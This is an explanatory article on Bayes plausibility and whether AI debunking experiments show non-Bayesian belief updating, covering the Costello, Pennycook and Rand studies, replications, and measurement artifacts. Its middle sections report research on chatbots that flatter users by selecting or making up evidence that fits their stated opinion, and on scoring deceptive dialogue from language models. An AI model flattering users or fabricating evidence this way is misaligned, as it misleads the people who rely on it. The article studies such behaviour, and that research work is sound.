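# AI persuasion experiments as tests of Bayesian belief updating

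## What does Bayes plausibility require of a person's beliefs?

Bayes plausibility is a condition, best known from economics, on how a rational person's beliefs can change. Before she learns something new, the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal her current belief. She may change her mind drastically, but she cannot expect her belief to move in a particular direction on average.

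Results from experiments with conversational AI appear to conflict with this condition. Since 2023, researchers have asked large numbers of people how confident they are in a conspiracy theory or a political claim, had them discuss it briefly with a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) instructed to argue one side, and then asked again. On average, confidence moves toward the side the researchers picked. Such a predictable shift seems impossible if the participants were following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

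Whether it is impossible matters for telling manipulation from honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as influence that compromises a person's reasoning. Defining manipulation as a departure from Bayesian updating would make that idea precise, but only if a test could detect such departures in real people.

### Priors, signals and odds

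For a claim that is either true or false, a person's prior is the probability she gives it before the conversation, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The signal is whatever she learns in between, including how strong the AI's case was. If she believes the claim and the AI's best argument against it is weak, she may reasonably end up more confident in it.

What a signal is worth depends on its likelihood, meaning how probable that signal is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so that a belief of 0.80 becomes odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then reads

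$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid s)}{P(\text{false}\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{true})}{P(s\mid\text{false})}.$$

Dividing posterior odds by prior odds gives the Bayes factor, the weight of the evidence received. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, and a factor of 1/3 cuts them to a third, whatever their starting value.

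### The condition and its proof

Write $p$ for the prior, $p_s$ for the posterior after signal $s$, and $q(s)$ for the probability she gives in advance to receiving that signal. Bayes plausibility is the requirement that

$$\sum_s q(s)\,p_s = p.$$

The proof takes one line. For a Bayesian, $q(s)\,p_s$ is the probability that she receives $s$ and the claim is true, so adding up over all the signals gives back the probability that the claim is true:

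$$\sum_s q(s)\,p_s=\sum_s P(\text{true and }s)=P(\text{true})=p.$$

Bayes plausibility requires that the probability a person expects to give a claim, on average, after seeing new evidence equal the probability she gives it now. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.80 but expects, on average, to give it 0.65 after tonight's conversation. Then she already thinks the evidence she is about to hear favors a lower figure, and she has no reason to wait for it before lowering her probability.

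The same reasoning applies at every turn of a longer conversation, so her beliefs form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value.

The term "Bayes plausible" comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), who asked in *Bayesian Persuasion* how far one party can sway a fully rational other by choosing what information she gets. They showed that averaging to the prior is the only requirement, since some signal can produce any distribution of posteriors that meets it. They credit several forerunners for the underlying observation, the closest being Aumann and Maschler (1995), who used very similar methods to analyze repeated games with incomplete information.

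Bayes plausibility requires a person's expected belief after seeing evidence to equal her prior belief, but evidence can still have a large effect on her decisions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a judge gives a defendant a 0.3 probability of guilt and will convict at 0.5 or more. A prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent three times in seven, and he must report the result honestly. An incriminating result comes up 60 percent of the time and raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5, so she convicts. A clearing result lowers it to zero. Her average belief is still 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 plus 0.4 × 0), but the conviction rate has risen from zero to 60 percent, even though she knew how the investigation was designed. An experiment that counted how many people crossed some threshold could likewise find a large one-way effect among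 perfect Bayesians. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies this framework to AI, with the persuader again choosing among Bayes-plausible distributions of belief.

### A believer at 0.80

In the next example, the person in the judge's role assigns a conspiracy theory a probability of 0.80 and is about to discuss it with an AI. She thinks the AI will produce a strong rebuttal with probability 0.3 if the theory is true, since there are clever arguments against true claims, and with probability 0.9 if it is false.

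| Signal | If true | If false | Her overall probability | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rebuttal | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 1/3 | 0.571 |
| No strong rebuttal | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 7 | 0.966 |

The overall probability of a strong rebuttal is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.42. If it arrives, her odds fall from 4 to 4/3, a belief of 0.571. If it does not, her odds rise to 28, a belief of 0.966. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.42 × 0.571 + 0.58 × 0.966 = 0.80, which equals her starting belief.

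A strong rebuttal would lower her confidence by almost 23 points, while its absence would raise it by fewer than 17. Her expected change is still zero, because she thinks the smaller move is more likely. So the size of the drop among people who heard a strong rebuttal is not evidence that they are irrational. A Bayesian's confidence should fall a long way when she hears one, provided that it would have risen if she had not.

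A Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior when both are expressed as probabilities, but it may not on other scales. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the believer starts at 1.39 and can expect to finish at 2.05, even though she updates correctly. Participants' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 can therefore test Bayes plausibility only to the extent that they behave like probabilities.

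### Whose average?

The weights 0.42 and 0.58 are the believer's subjective signal distribution, or how often she expects each signal. An experiment can only sample from the true signal distribution, which is how often each signal actually occurs when people talk to this AI about these claims.

Suppose she has underestimated the AI, and it can produce what she would call a strong rebuttal in 80 of 100 conversations, whether the theory is true or false. She still applies Bayes' rule correctly to each signal and ends up at 0.571 or 0.966, as before. But the average belief among people like her is now 0.8 × 0.571 + 0.2 × 0.966, or about 0.65. Average belief has dropped by 15 points because they misjudged how often the AI produces strong rebuttals, and anyone familiar with the AI could have predicted the direction of the change. They received no real evidence about the theory, since a strong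 rebuttal was equally likely whether it was true or false.

*Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi, 2021) makes the general point that a Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale under her own expectations. A test on observed averages is therefore valid only if those expectations match the process that generates her signals. A group can fail the test because its members are not Bayesian or because they are mistaken about which signals to expect. Molavi proves that almost no pattern of beliefs can show which is the case unless their expectations are known.

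Differences in the prior have a similar effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both parties start from the same prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, considers parties with different priors, such as a politician who designs a policy trial to get more effort from a bureaucrat with different views about the policy. Parties who disagree about the facts will generally also disagree about which signals are likely. A debunker who thinks a conspiracy theory is probably false expects strong rebuttals more often than a believer does. He therefore expects her confidence to fall and she does not, though both may be reasoning correctly from their own priors.

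When a chatbot doesn't behave as listeners expect, it can also seriously mislead them without shifting their average belief. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who start at 0.5 on some question and talk to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user voices an opinion and the chatbot replies with one item of evidence. Each honest item is weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.5 one way or the other. The naive user believes that the chatbot picks items at random and reports them truthfully, and she updates on every reply by Bayes' rule. But the chatbot sometimes picks, or makes up, whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. When it did this in every round, about half of the simulated users became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

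But the other half drifted toward the true answer, depending on which opinion they had happened to voice first. By symmetry, the average belief across all of them stays at 0.5, so a comparison of means before and after would have shown no change. Such a comparison cannot establish that people are non-Bayesian if the mean shifts, or that their expectations are sound if it doesn't.

Simulated users fell into false certainty much less often when they knew the chatbot might flatter them and tried to infer how often it did. But when the true rate of flattery was between 10 and 50 percent, they still fell into it more often than with an impartial chatbot.

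This is a problem for defining manipulation as non-Bayesian updating, because by that definition none of these users has been manipulated. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead scores deception by how far a listener's beliefs end up from the facts. The listener in its formal model also updates by Bayes' rule, and assumes that whatever the speaker states is very probably true. The score can therefore detect misplaced trust, but it does not show whether the listener reasoned badly.

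### Three explanations for a mean shift

There are therefore three possible explanations when an AI conversation lowers average belief in a conspiracy theory. People may be updating in a non-Bayesian way, for example by giving a fluent argument more weight than its likelihoods justify. They may be applying Bayes' rule correctly to mistaken priors or expectations, because they started out too sure of the theory or misjudged what the AI would say. Or belief may fall because the theory is false and the AI supplies real evidence against it.

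The non-Bayesian explanation has the longest history of supporting evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses Bayes' rule as its benchmark but notes that decades of work in psychology and behavioral economics have found people departing from it. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derived a test from the martingale property and applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20 percent more than their gain in certainty justified.

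Non-Bayesian updating includes errors that move average belief in different directions. Augenblick and Rabin model several of them by raising the prior odds or the Bayes factor to some power before multiplying. Suppose the believer who starts at 0.80 encounters strong rebuttals exactly as often as she expects. If she overreacts, squaring each Bayes factor, her average posterior falls to 0.71. If she neglects her prior, taking the square root of her prior odds, it also falls to about 0.71. If she underreacts, taking the square root of each Bayes factor, it rises to 0.82. So for someone who starts out fairly sure and has correct expectations about the evidence, overreaction or neglect of the prior could explain a fall in average belief after debunking, but underreaction could not.

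The explanations can also be true at the same time, for the same person in the same experiment. If the believer underreacts and the AI is also better than she supposed, giving a strong rebuttal in 80 of 100 conversations, her average posterior is 0.74. The six-point drop that a researcher records is then the sum of two errors with opposite effects on her average.

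## What did the conspiracy-debunking dialogues measure and find?

In the best-known experiments on AI persuasion, a language model argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant already believes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported two such experiments on American adults recruited online. Later researchers have mostly followed their design.

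### The 2024 experiments

Participants first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest version of OpenAI's GPT-4, condensed each description into a single sentence. Participants rated their confidence that this sentence was true from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with labels at 25 (probably false), 50 (uncertain) and 75 (probably true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50, reasoning that such people did not believe the theory.

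In Study 1, the researchers then randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to a debunking conversation. They gave the model each participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported. The participant's written reasons served as the opening message, so the model's first reply could address that person's evidence. The three rounds of exchange took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The other 40 percent spent three rounds with the same model on a neutral topic: the American medical system, their past experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone then rated the original sentence again.

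As first reported, ratings in Study 1 fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2 the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Study 2 was nearly the same as Study 1, but the researchers dropped an opening questionnaire about 15 popular conspiracy theories. They suspected that reading the list had made some theories more salient and so raised the belief people reported.

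The researchers also counted how many people in Study 1 ended up below 50. In the original analysis, 27.4 percent of the debunking group and 2.4 percent of the control group did. These percentages are not a reliable conversion rate, because nobody in the sample had started below 50, so people could only cross the line downward. As the example of the judge and the prosecutor showed, the number of people on one side of a threshold can also change a lot while average belief stays the same.

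The researchers used the questionnaire on popular theories to look for spillover, meaning changes in beliefs that the conversation had not touched. In Study 1, average belief across the 15 theories (excluding the one under discussion, if it was on the list) fell by 3.05 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. In Study 2, people in the debunking group also said they were more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Spillover can be reasonable, because someone who learns that her evidence for one theory came from an unreliable source has grounds to doubt whatever else she took from that source.

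The effect followed a u-shaped curve across people's first ratings, although allowing for this improved the statistical model's fit only slightly. The effect was smaller among people who considered the theory important to their worldview, but even among those who gave it the highest importance, belief ratings fell by an estimated 5.8 points more than in the control group.

However, point drops are a poor way to compare people who start with different levels of belief. A Bayes factor of 1/3 lowers a belief of 0.63 by 27 points, a belief of 0.80 by 23 and a belief of 0.95 by fewer than 9. Even if every participant received equally strong evidence, the firmest believers would show some of the smallest drops. A small drop near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence that firm believers resist argument.

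### The correction of 2026

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems in a paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors learned that some of their reported values were hard to reproduce and then found two errors. Their analysis code did not apply the screening criteria consistently with the article, and a mistake in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

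The original article is inconsistent about how many people in Study 1 rated their theory below the midpoint. The figure in the main text is 3.5 percent of the 1,055 people who completed the first measures, or about 37 people, but the figure in the methods section is 56.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected tables in September 2026 in the article's public data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). After the corrected screening, 748 participants remain in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. The total is 2,094, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and 2,044 of them gave both ratings. They also specify that the headline calculations use model-based standard errors, not the robust ones described in the article. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects. The archive's summary still gives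 a reduction in belief of about 20 percent but lists no corrected effects in points, so 16.8 and 12.3 points, like the other effects from these two studies, are the original 2024 values.

In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Retraction Watch reports that Costello, an author of the original study, said none of the findings or conclusions would change. Better reassurance comes from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not involved in the original work. He told the same outlet that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

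### Replications on other theories

Most of the published replications come from overlapping teams, so they support the claim that the effect extends to other theories and models more strongly than the claim that outsiders can reproduce it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Confidence in the theories fell 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogues than in a control group that discussed working from home. *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of the dialogue and found that the effect held up in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a preregistered experiment with 955 participants, found that the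 effect did not depend on people knowing that they were talking to a machine.

Effects have been smaller for conspiracy theories about very recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment on 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some were Democrats who thought the attempt was faked, and some were Republicans who thought it was an inside job. The dialogue lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations relative to an unrelated chat or a fact sheet, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the original studies. A later experiment by the same team covered the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Across the two events, confidence in the theories fell by about seven points relative to an unrelated chat, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy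 theories*.

When hard facts were scarce, the model relied more on warning people against jumping to conclusions. Such warnings offer little new evidence about the event. They may work mainly by showing people that their first rating was too high given what they knew, which would mean the error was in their prior.

Election denial has proved harder to shift. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues asked conservative Americans, 87 percent of whom had voted for Trump in 2020, how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome of that year's presidential election. In their second study, with 598 participants, the rating fell 2.8 points more after a debunking conversation than after one about cats and dogs. That figure is for the sample they had specified in advance; in their main analysis the difference was 5.1 points. Among participants in the 2024 experiments who had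 themselves brought up fraud in the 2020 election, ratings fell by 10.6 points. The effect of talking to an AI clearly varies, but it's hard to say how much of this gap comes from the people and how much from the question.

The largest set of conversations was collected outside any controlled experiment, on DebunkBot, a public website Costello and colleagues opened where anyone could argue about a theory with the model. It drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first months, although most did not finish a conversation. About a third of those who finished kept their data private. Of the rest, Dollman (2025) found in *Debunkbot Analysis* that 61 percent became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The users were mostly white and very highly educated, and 68 percent of those who gave a party affiliation were Democrats or leaned that way.

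The site had no control group, so its data cannot show how many of these changes the conversation caused. The percentages alone do not conflict with Bayes plausibility, which concerns the average change and not the number of people who move each way. But for the average change to be zero, the 17 percent who became more certain would have had to rise about 3.6 times as far, on average, as the 61 percent fell, and people who start at 80 or 90 do not have room to rise that far.

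### Are the two ratings a prior and a posterior?

These results can test Bayesian updating only if we read the first rating as the participant's prior and the second as her posterior. On that reading, the shifts imply fairly weak evidence. Rabb and colleagues report average ratings of 82.3 before the debunking conversation and 67.4 after it. A single person who moved between those figures would have gone from odds of 4.6 to odds of 2.1, a Bayes factor of about 0.44. She would have treated what she heard as a little over twice as likely if the theory was false as if it was true. That seems a modest response to several rounds of tailored rebuttal, and the 15-point drop alone does not suggest that anyone overreacted.

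One reason to doubt this reading is that participants had just written out the case for their theory, and nothing against it, when they gave the first rating. If the writing raised their confidence for a few minutes, some of the later fall would be a return to normal. But the control group did the same writing, so comparing the groups should correct for this.

A second problem is that participants may interpret the sentence differently after the conversation. Someone who agrees that "the government hid the truth about the assassination" might at first have a murder plot in mind, and later a few embarrassed officials. Her rating could then stay high even though she had given up the theory. A rating could also drop because the participant now read the sentence more strictly. Costello and colleagues could partly check whether the AI's wording mattered, because the theories of 303 people closely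 resembled an item in the opening questionnaire, which the model had not written. The effect on ratings of those items was 12.0 points. Rabb and colleagues made a similar comparison and found an effect of 11.7 points, against 13.1 for the personal statement. So the effect does not depend on the AI's summaries, although people can also reinterpret a fixed sentence.

How people use the scale is a more serious problem. Dollman found that the most common pair of ratings on the DebunkBot site was 100 before and 100 after, given by 9 percent of users. Another 6 percent gave 0 both times, and 3 percent gave 50 both times. The site's slider starts at 50, so a visitor who clicks through without moving it is recorded as answering 50 twice. Others may choose 50 whenever they are unsure, whether their actual probability is 0.3 or 0.7.

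Bunching of this kind can create a mean shift among perfect Bayesians. Suppose that people update correctly but report the nearest of the five labeled points. The believer from the earlier example starts at 0.80, which she reports as 75. She has a 0.42 chance of ending at 0.571, reported as 50, and a 0.58 chance of ending at 0.966, reported as 100. Her expected second rating is

$$0.42\times 50+0.58\times 100=79,$$

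so her rating can be expected to rise by four points while her expected belief stays at 0.80.

Now take someone who starts at 0.90 and has the same views about when strong rebuttals appear. She reports 100. She has a 0.36 chance of hearing a strong rebuttal and ending at 0.75, reported as 75, and a 0.64 chance of ending at 0.984, reported as 100. Her expected second rating is

$$0.36\times 75+0.64\times 100=91.$$

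Her rating falls by nine points on average, although her beliefs satisfy Bayes plausibility exactly. If many participants are very confident and round up to "definitely true", the average rating will fall in a similar way.

A control group does not correct for this rounding. Its members hear nothing about the theory, so a person who gives it a probability of 0.90 reports 100 both times, and the full nine points remain when a researcher subtracts one group's change from the other's. Real participants round less coarsely than this, since many use the numbers between the labels, and nobody knows how much of the 12 to 17 points comes from rounding. Comparing the groups correctly shows that the conversation lowered the ratings, but not that the average underlying probability fell by the same amount.

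### Regression to the mean

The rule that excluded people below 50 can also lower the average rating, even if nobody learns anything. A rating reflects a person's settled view and chance influences, such as her mood that day or a careless movement of the slider. Some people whose settled view is near the cutoff get into the study because chance raised their first rating. Chance is as likely to lower their second rating as to raise it, so their second ratings will be lower on average. This is called regression to the mean.

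In a hypothetical group of 200 people whose views never change, half have a view of 55 and half have a view of 75. Each rating they give is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low.

| Settled view | First rating | People | In the study? | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 50 | No | 55 |
| 55 | 65 | 50 | Yes | 55 |
| 75 | 65 | 50 | Yes | 75 |
| 75 | 85 | 50 | Yes | 75 |

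All 200 people average 65 on both occasions. But the 150 who enter the study average 71.7 the first time and 68.3 the second, a fall of more than three points without any conversation. A control group selected by the same rule falls by the same amount, so subtracting its change removes the artifact. The control chats about firefighters and pets are useful mainly for this reason.

Regression to the mean seems to have had only a small effect. In the original analysis, belief in the control group fell by 1.04 percent of its starting value in Study 1 and 2.94 percent in Study 2, compared with 21.43 and 19.41 percent in the debunking groups. Even if regression to the mean caused the whole decline in the control groups, it would account for only about 5 percent of the debunking group's decline in the first study and 15 percent in the second. Participants had already described the theory as one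 they found credible, so the cutoff excluded few people. The second rating also came only minutes after the first, so most people could probably remember their earlier answer.

Regression to the mean is much easier to see in the questionnaire on popular theories. Across all 15 theories, the control group's average belief rose by 1.64 points after unrelated chats. When Costello and colleagues counted only the theories that each participant had initially rated above 50, the same group's average fell by 3.32 points. The debunking group's average fell by 9.39 points on this restricted measure, so comparing that group's ratings before and after, without the control group, would have overstated the effect by about half.

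Longer gaps between ratings allow more regression to the mean. Rabb and colleagues saw virtually no change in their control group's ratings right after the conversation, but a month later the ratings had drifted downward, which the researchers attribute to this effect.

Subtracting the control group's change works only if the two groups remain comparable, and they may not if people drop out. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, only 1.8 percent of participants dropped out, with no sign of a difference between the groups. In the first study by Hopkins and colleagues, 15 percent dropped out of the chat version of the debunking conversation, compared with 7 percent in a version where the model disagreed without giving evidence. If those who quit were the ones most annoyed by the AI's arguments, the average among those who stayed would exaggerate how persuasive the AI was. Rabb and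 colleagues checked for this by assuming that everyone who dropped out during the dialogue would have shown no change, and their result held.

### The wish to please the experimenter

After spending eight minutes reading why her theory is wrong, a participant can guess which answer the researchers hope she will give when they ask about it again. Psychologists call the resulting change in participants' answers a demand effect. If she still gives the theory a probability of 0.80 but marks 65 to be agreeable, her rating provides no information about how she updates her beliefs. The control group cannot correct for this, because a chat about cats and dogs gives participants no hint of which answer about a conspiracy theory would be welcome.

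Rabb and colleagues addressed the problem with a third group. They told these participants that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, but gave no arguments. If people lower their ratings to please researchers, this message should prompt them to do so. Confidence fell 9.3 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the message alone, and 13.1 points more than in the control group, so the effect of the message alone was about four points. The researchers conclude that demand effects cannot explain their result. They also cite earlier research that found very little evidence of such effects in online surveys.

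Their argument is good but not conclusive. It assumes that one disapproving message creates as much pressure as a whole conversation. In a conversation, the participant has to reply to each argument, often politely, and may have conceded a point or two in writing before the second rating. She might then feel awkward about repeating her first answer. Still, nine points is a large change to attribute to awkwardness, and it would be surprising if demand explained most of the effect.

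The experiments on election denial leave more doubt about whether the arguments themselves changed beliefs. In their second study, Hopkins and colleagues included a version in which the model had to make clear that it considered the claims of fraud false but could not use facts, counterevidence or reasoning. In the sample specified in advance, this version lowered the rating for whether fraud changed the 2020 outcome by 3.3 points more than a chat about pets did, and the version with arguments lowered it by 2.8 points more. On this question, the arguments added nothing measurable to plain disagreement. But participants also rated a summary of their own claims about the election, as in the 2024 experiments. On that rating, disagreement alone had no effect, while the arguments lowered confidence by 3.1 points. In the paper's main analysis, the arguments also did better on the first question,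 with a fall of 5.1 points against 2.3 for disagreement alone, and the 2.3-point fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Visitors to the DebunkBot site may instead have felt pressure to keep their beliefs. The landing page invites them to test their beliefs against an AI, and Dollman thought this made keeping one's belief feel like winning. Most visitors still became less certain. However, people who visit a debunking site out of curiosity may be happy to play along, and some did not believe the theory they entered.

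Some changes that happen without an argument may also reflect Bayesian updating rather than politeness. A participant who learns that researchers regard her theory as a dangerous falsehood, or that a well-informed AI rejects it, has received evidence. If she thinks such sources are more likely to reject a theory when it is false, she should lower her probability under Bayes' rule, even though nobody has given her a reason. The four-point change that Rabb and colleagues measured after the bare message could therefore be demand, honest updating on someone else's judgment, or some of each.

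## Can average belief in a false claim fall if everyone follows Bayes' rule?

Average belief in a false claim should fall if people update by Bayes' rule, have correct expectations about the evidence, and receive evidence that bears on the claim. This is consistent with Bayes plausibility, which requires a person's expected belief after seeing the evidence to equal their current belief. Someone who is unsure about a claim calculates that expectation over two cases, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, while an experiment on a false claim covers only the second case.

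The believer from the earlier example starts at 0.80 and ends at 0.571 after a strong rebuttal or 0.966 without one. Suppose that she is right about how often the AI produces one: with probability 0.3 if the theory is true and 0.9 if it is false. If the theory is false, people like her will end up on average at

$$0.9\times 0.571+0.1\times 0.966=0.611.$$

If it is true, they will end up on average at

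$$0.3\times 0.571+0.7\times 0.966=0.847.$$

She doesn't know which average applies, so she weights them by her prior, and 0.8 × 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.611 gives 0.80 again.

If a researcher recruits a thousand such believers in a false theory, their average belief will therefore fall by about 19 points. In the earlier version of the example, it fell by 15 points because the believers had misjudged the AI. Here they have judged the AI correctly, and their belief falls further because the quality of the rebuttal is now real evidence about the theory.

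### Why the average moves toward the truth

The result does not depend on the numbers in the example. Write $a(s)$ for the probability of signal $s$ if the claim is true, $b(s)$ for its probability if the claim is false, and $p$ for the prior. Her overall probability of receiving the signal is $q(s)=p\,a(s)+(1-p)\,b(s)$. After receiving it, she gives a probability of $(1-p)\,b(s)/q(s)$ to the claim being false. If the claim is in fact false, signals arrive with frequency $b(s)$, so on average she gives its falsehood a probability of

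$$(1-p)\sum_s \frac{b(s)^2}{q(s)}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, shows that the sum is at least 1:

$$1=\Big(\sum_s b(s)\Big)^2=\Big(\sum_s \frac{b(s)}{\sqrt{q(s)}}\sqrt{q(s)}\Big)^2\le \sum_s\frac{b(s)^2}{q(s)}\,\sum_s q(s)=\sum_s\frac{b(s)^2}{q(s)}.$$

So the probability she gives to the claim being false averages at least $1-p$, and her belief in the claim averages at most $p$. These averages equal their bounds only if every signal is as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, in which case the conversation contains no evidence about the claim. In the example, the sum is 1.946, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives 0.389, which leaves an average belief of 0.611.

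Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved the stronger result that even the logarithm of the probability a Bayesian gives to the truth rises on average. In their example, Alice gives a probability of 0.1 to her die being loaded so that it lands on five 20 percent of the time. If it is loaded, her next throw has an 80 percent chance of not being a five, which would lower her probability to 0.0964. A five would raise it by more, and her average probability after one throw is 0.10064. Correct reasoning can therefore move most people slightly away from the truth while moving their average belief toward it.

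Francetich and Kreps trace the result to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who attributed it to Turing. When they asked colleagues in economics and statistics, nobody claimed to know the result or was surprised by it. The more ardent Bayesians complained that it was an unnatural statement, presumably because only someone who already knows the truth can calculate this average. Researchers who study debunking usually do know the truth.

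The result also holds for a sequence of signals, even if they depend on one another, so it covers a conversation of several rounds. But it requires the person to have accurate likelihoods. Someone who is wrong about how often the AI produces strong rebuttals may move away from the truth on average.

### The average Bayes factor

Average belief is a fairly blunt test, and the Bayes factor provides a sharper one. The Bayes factor in favor of the claim after signal $s$ is $a(s)/b(s)$. If the claim is false, its average over the signals that can occur is

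$$\sum_{s:\,b(s)>0} b(s)\,\frac{a(s)}{b(s)}=\sum_{s:\,b(s)>0}a(s)\le 1.$$

A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the claim is false, this ratio averages exactly 1 if every signal that is possible when the claim is true is also possible when it is false. The average is below 1 if some signals could occur only if the claim is true, such as an authentic confession by the plotters in an alleged conspiracy.

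In the example, both signals can occur whether the theory is true or false. If it is false, the average Bayes factor is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 7 = 1. The believer's odds start at 4 and move to 1.33 with probability 0.9 or to 28 with probability 0.1, so the average odds remain 4.

| | Before | Average after, if false | Average after, if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the theory | 0.80 | 0.611 | 0.847 |
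| Odds on the theory | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Average probability can fall while average odds stay the same, because the few people who hear no strong rebuttal raise their odds from 4 to 28 but their probability only from 0.80 to 0.966.

Conversely, if the Bayes factors on a false claim average 1 or less, some Bayesian with correct expectations could have produced them. Suppose that every participant's belief in a false theory falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in a debunking study. This can satisfy Bayes plausibility even though nobody's belief rose. Each participant's odds fell from 4 to 1.86, a Bayes factor of 0.46. She may have thought that the AI was certain to make a case against the theory if it was false, and had a 0.46 chance of making that case if it was true. In the remaining cases, she expected the AI to concede that the theory was right, which would have raised her belief to 1. Her expected posterior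 before the conversation would then have been 0.80, equal to her prior. No participant sees the concession because the theory is false.

So a fall in average odds on a false claim, however large or uniform, can never violate the condition, but a rise can. If people with the same prior become more confident in a false claim on average, their average odds must have risen too, and either they did not follow Bayes' rule or they had mistaken expectations about the signals. Studies in which an AI argues for something false are therefore a better place to look for violations than debunking studies.

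Average belief can also fall when people violate Bayes' rule. If 90 of 100 believers fall from 0.80 to 0.60 and the other ten rise to 0.99, average belief drops to 0.64, but average odds rise from 4 to more than 11.

Because the average Bayes factor for a false claim cannot exceed 1, at most one person in $k$ can have her odds on the claim multiplied by $k$ or more. The simulations of flattering chatbots by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues exceeded this limit, although a comparison of means did not reveal the problem. About half of the simulated users raised their probability for the false answer from 0.5 to at least 0.99, multiplying their odds by 99 or more. If their expectations had been correct, at most one in 99 could have done so.

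Average odds are hard to use with real ratings. A rating of 100 corresponds to infinite odds, so a single participant whose final rating is 100 makes the average infinite. Random errors near the top of the scale also inflate the average. Counting how many people cross a high threshold is safer, although rounding up to 100 would distort that count too.

### Were the believers calibrated?

Someone can start out 80 percent confident in a false theory and still follow Bayes' rule perfectly, because the rule does not determine the starting probability. However, a researcher can check whether such priors were reasonable by looking across many people and theories. People are calibrated if the claims they hold with 80 percent confidence are true 80 percent of the time, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

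Suppose 100 people each believe a different theory at 0.80 and are calibrated. Eighty of the theories are true, and their believers end up at 0.847 on average. The other 20 are false, and their believers end up at 0.611. The group's average stays at 0.80, so an experiment on calibrated people who have correct expectations about the AI should find no average change.

The participants in the 2024 experiments were far from calibrated. Costello and colleagues report that people named an unambiguously true conspiracy theory in 1.2 percent of cases. Since the researchers excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50, at least half of the theories in a calibrated sample would have been true. If 1.2 percent of the theories in the 100-person example were true, the group's average would fall from 0.80 to 0.614. This drop of 18.6 points is slightly larger than the 12 to 17 points that the experiments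 found, but the likelihoods in the example are invented, so the similarity is not evidence.

"Unambiguously true" is a demanding standard, and some of the other theories may be partly true or unresolved. The screening may also have removed some true beliefs. In Study 1, 20.6 percent of people either said they believed no conspiracy theory or described something that the AI classified as not conspiratorial, which might include a well-documented scandal. But even if all of these people had named true theories and were added back to the sample, true theories would make up less than a quarter of it.

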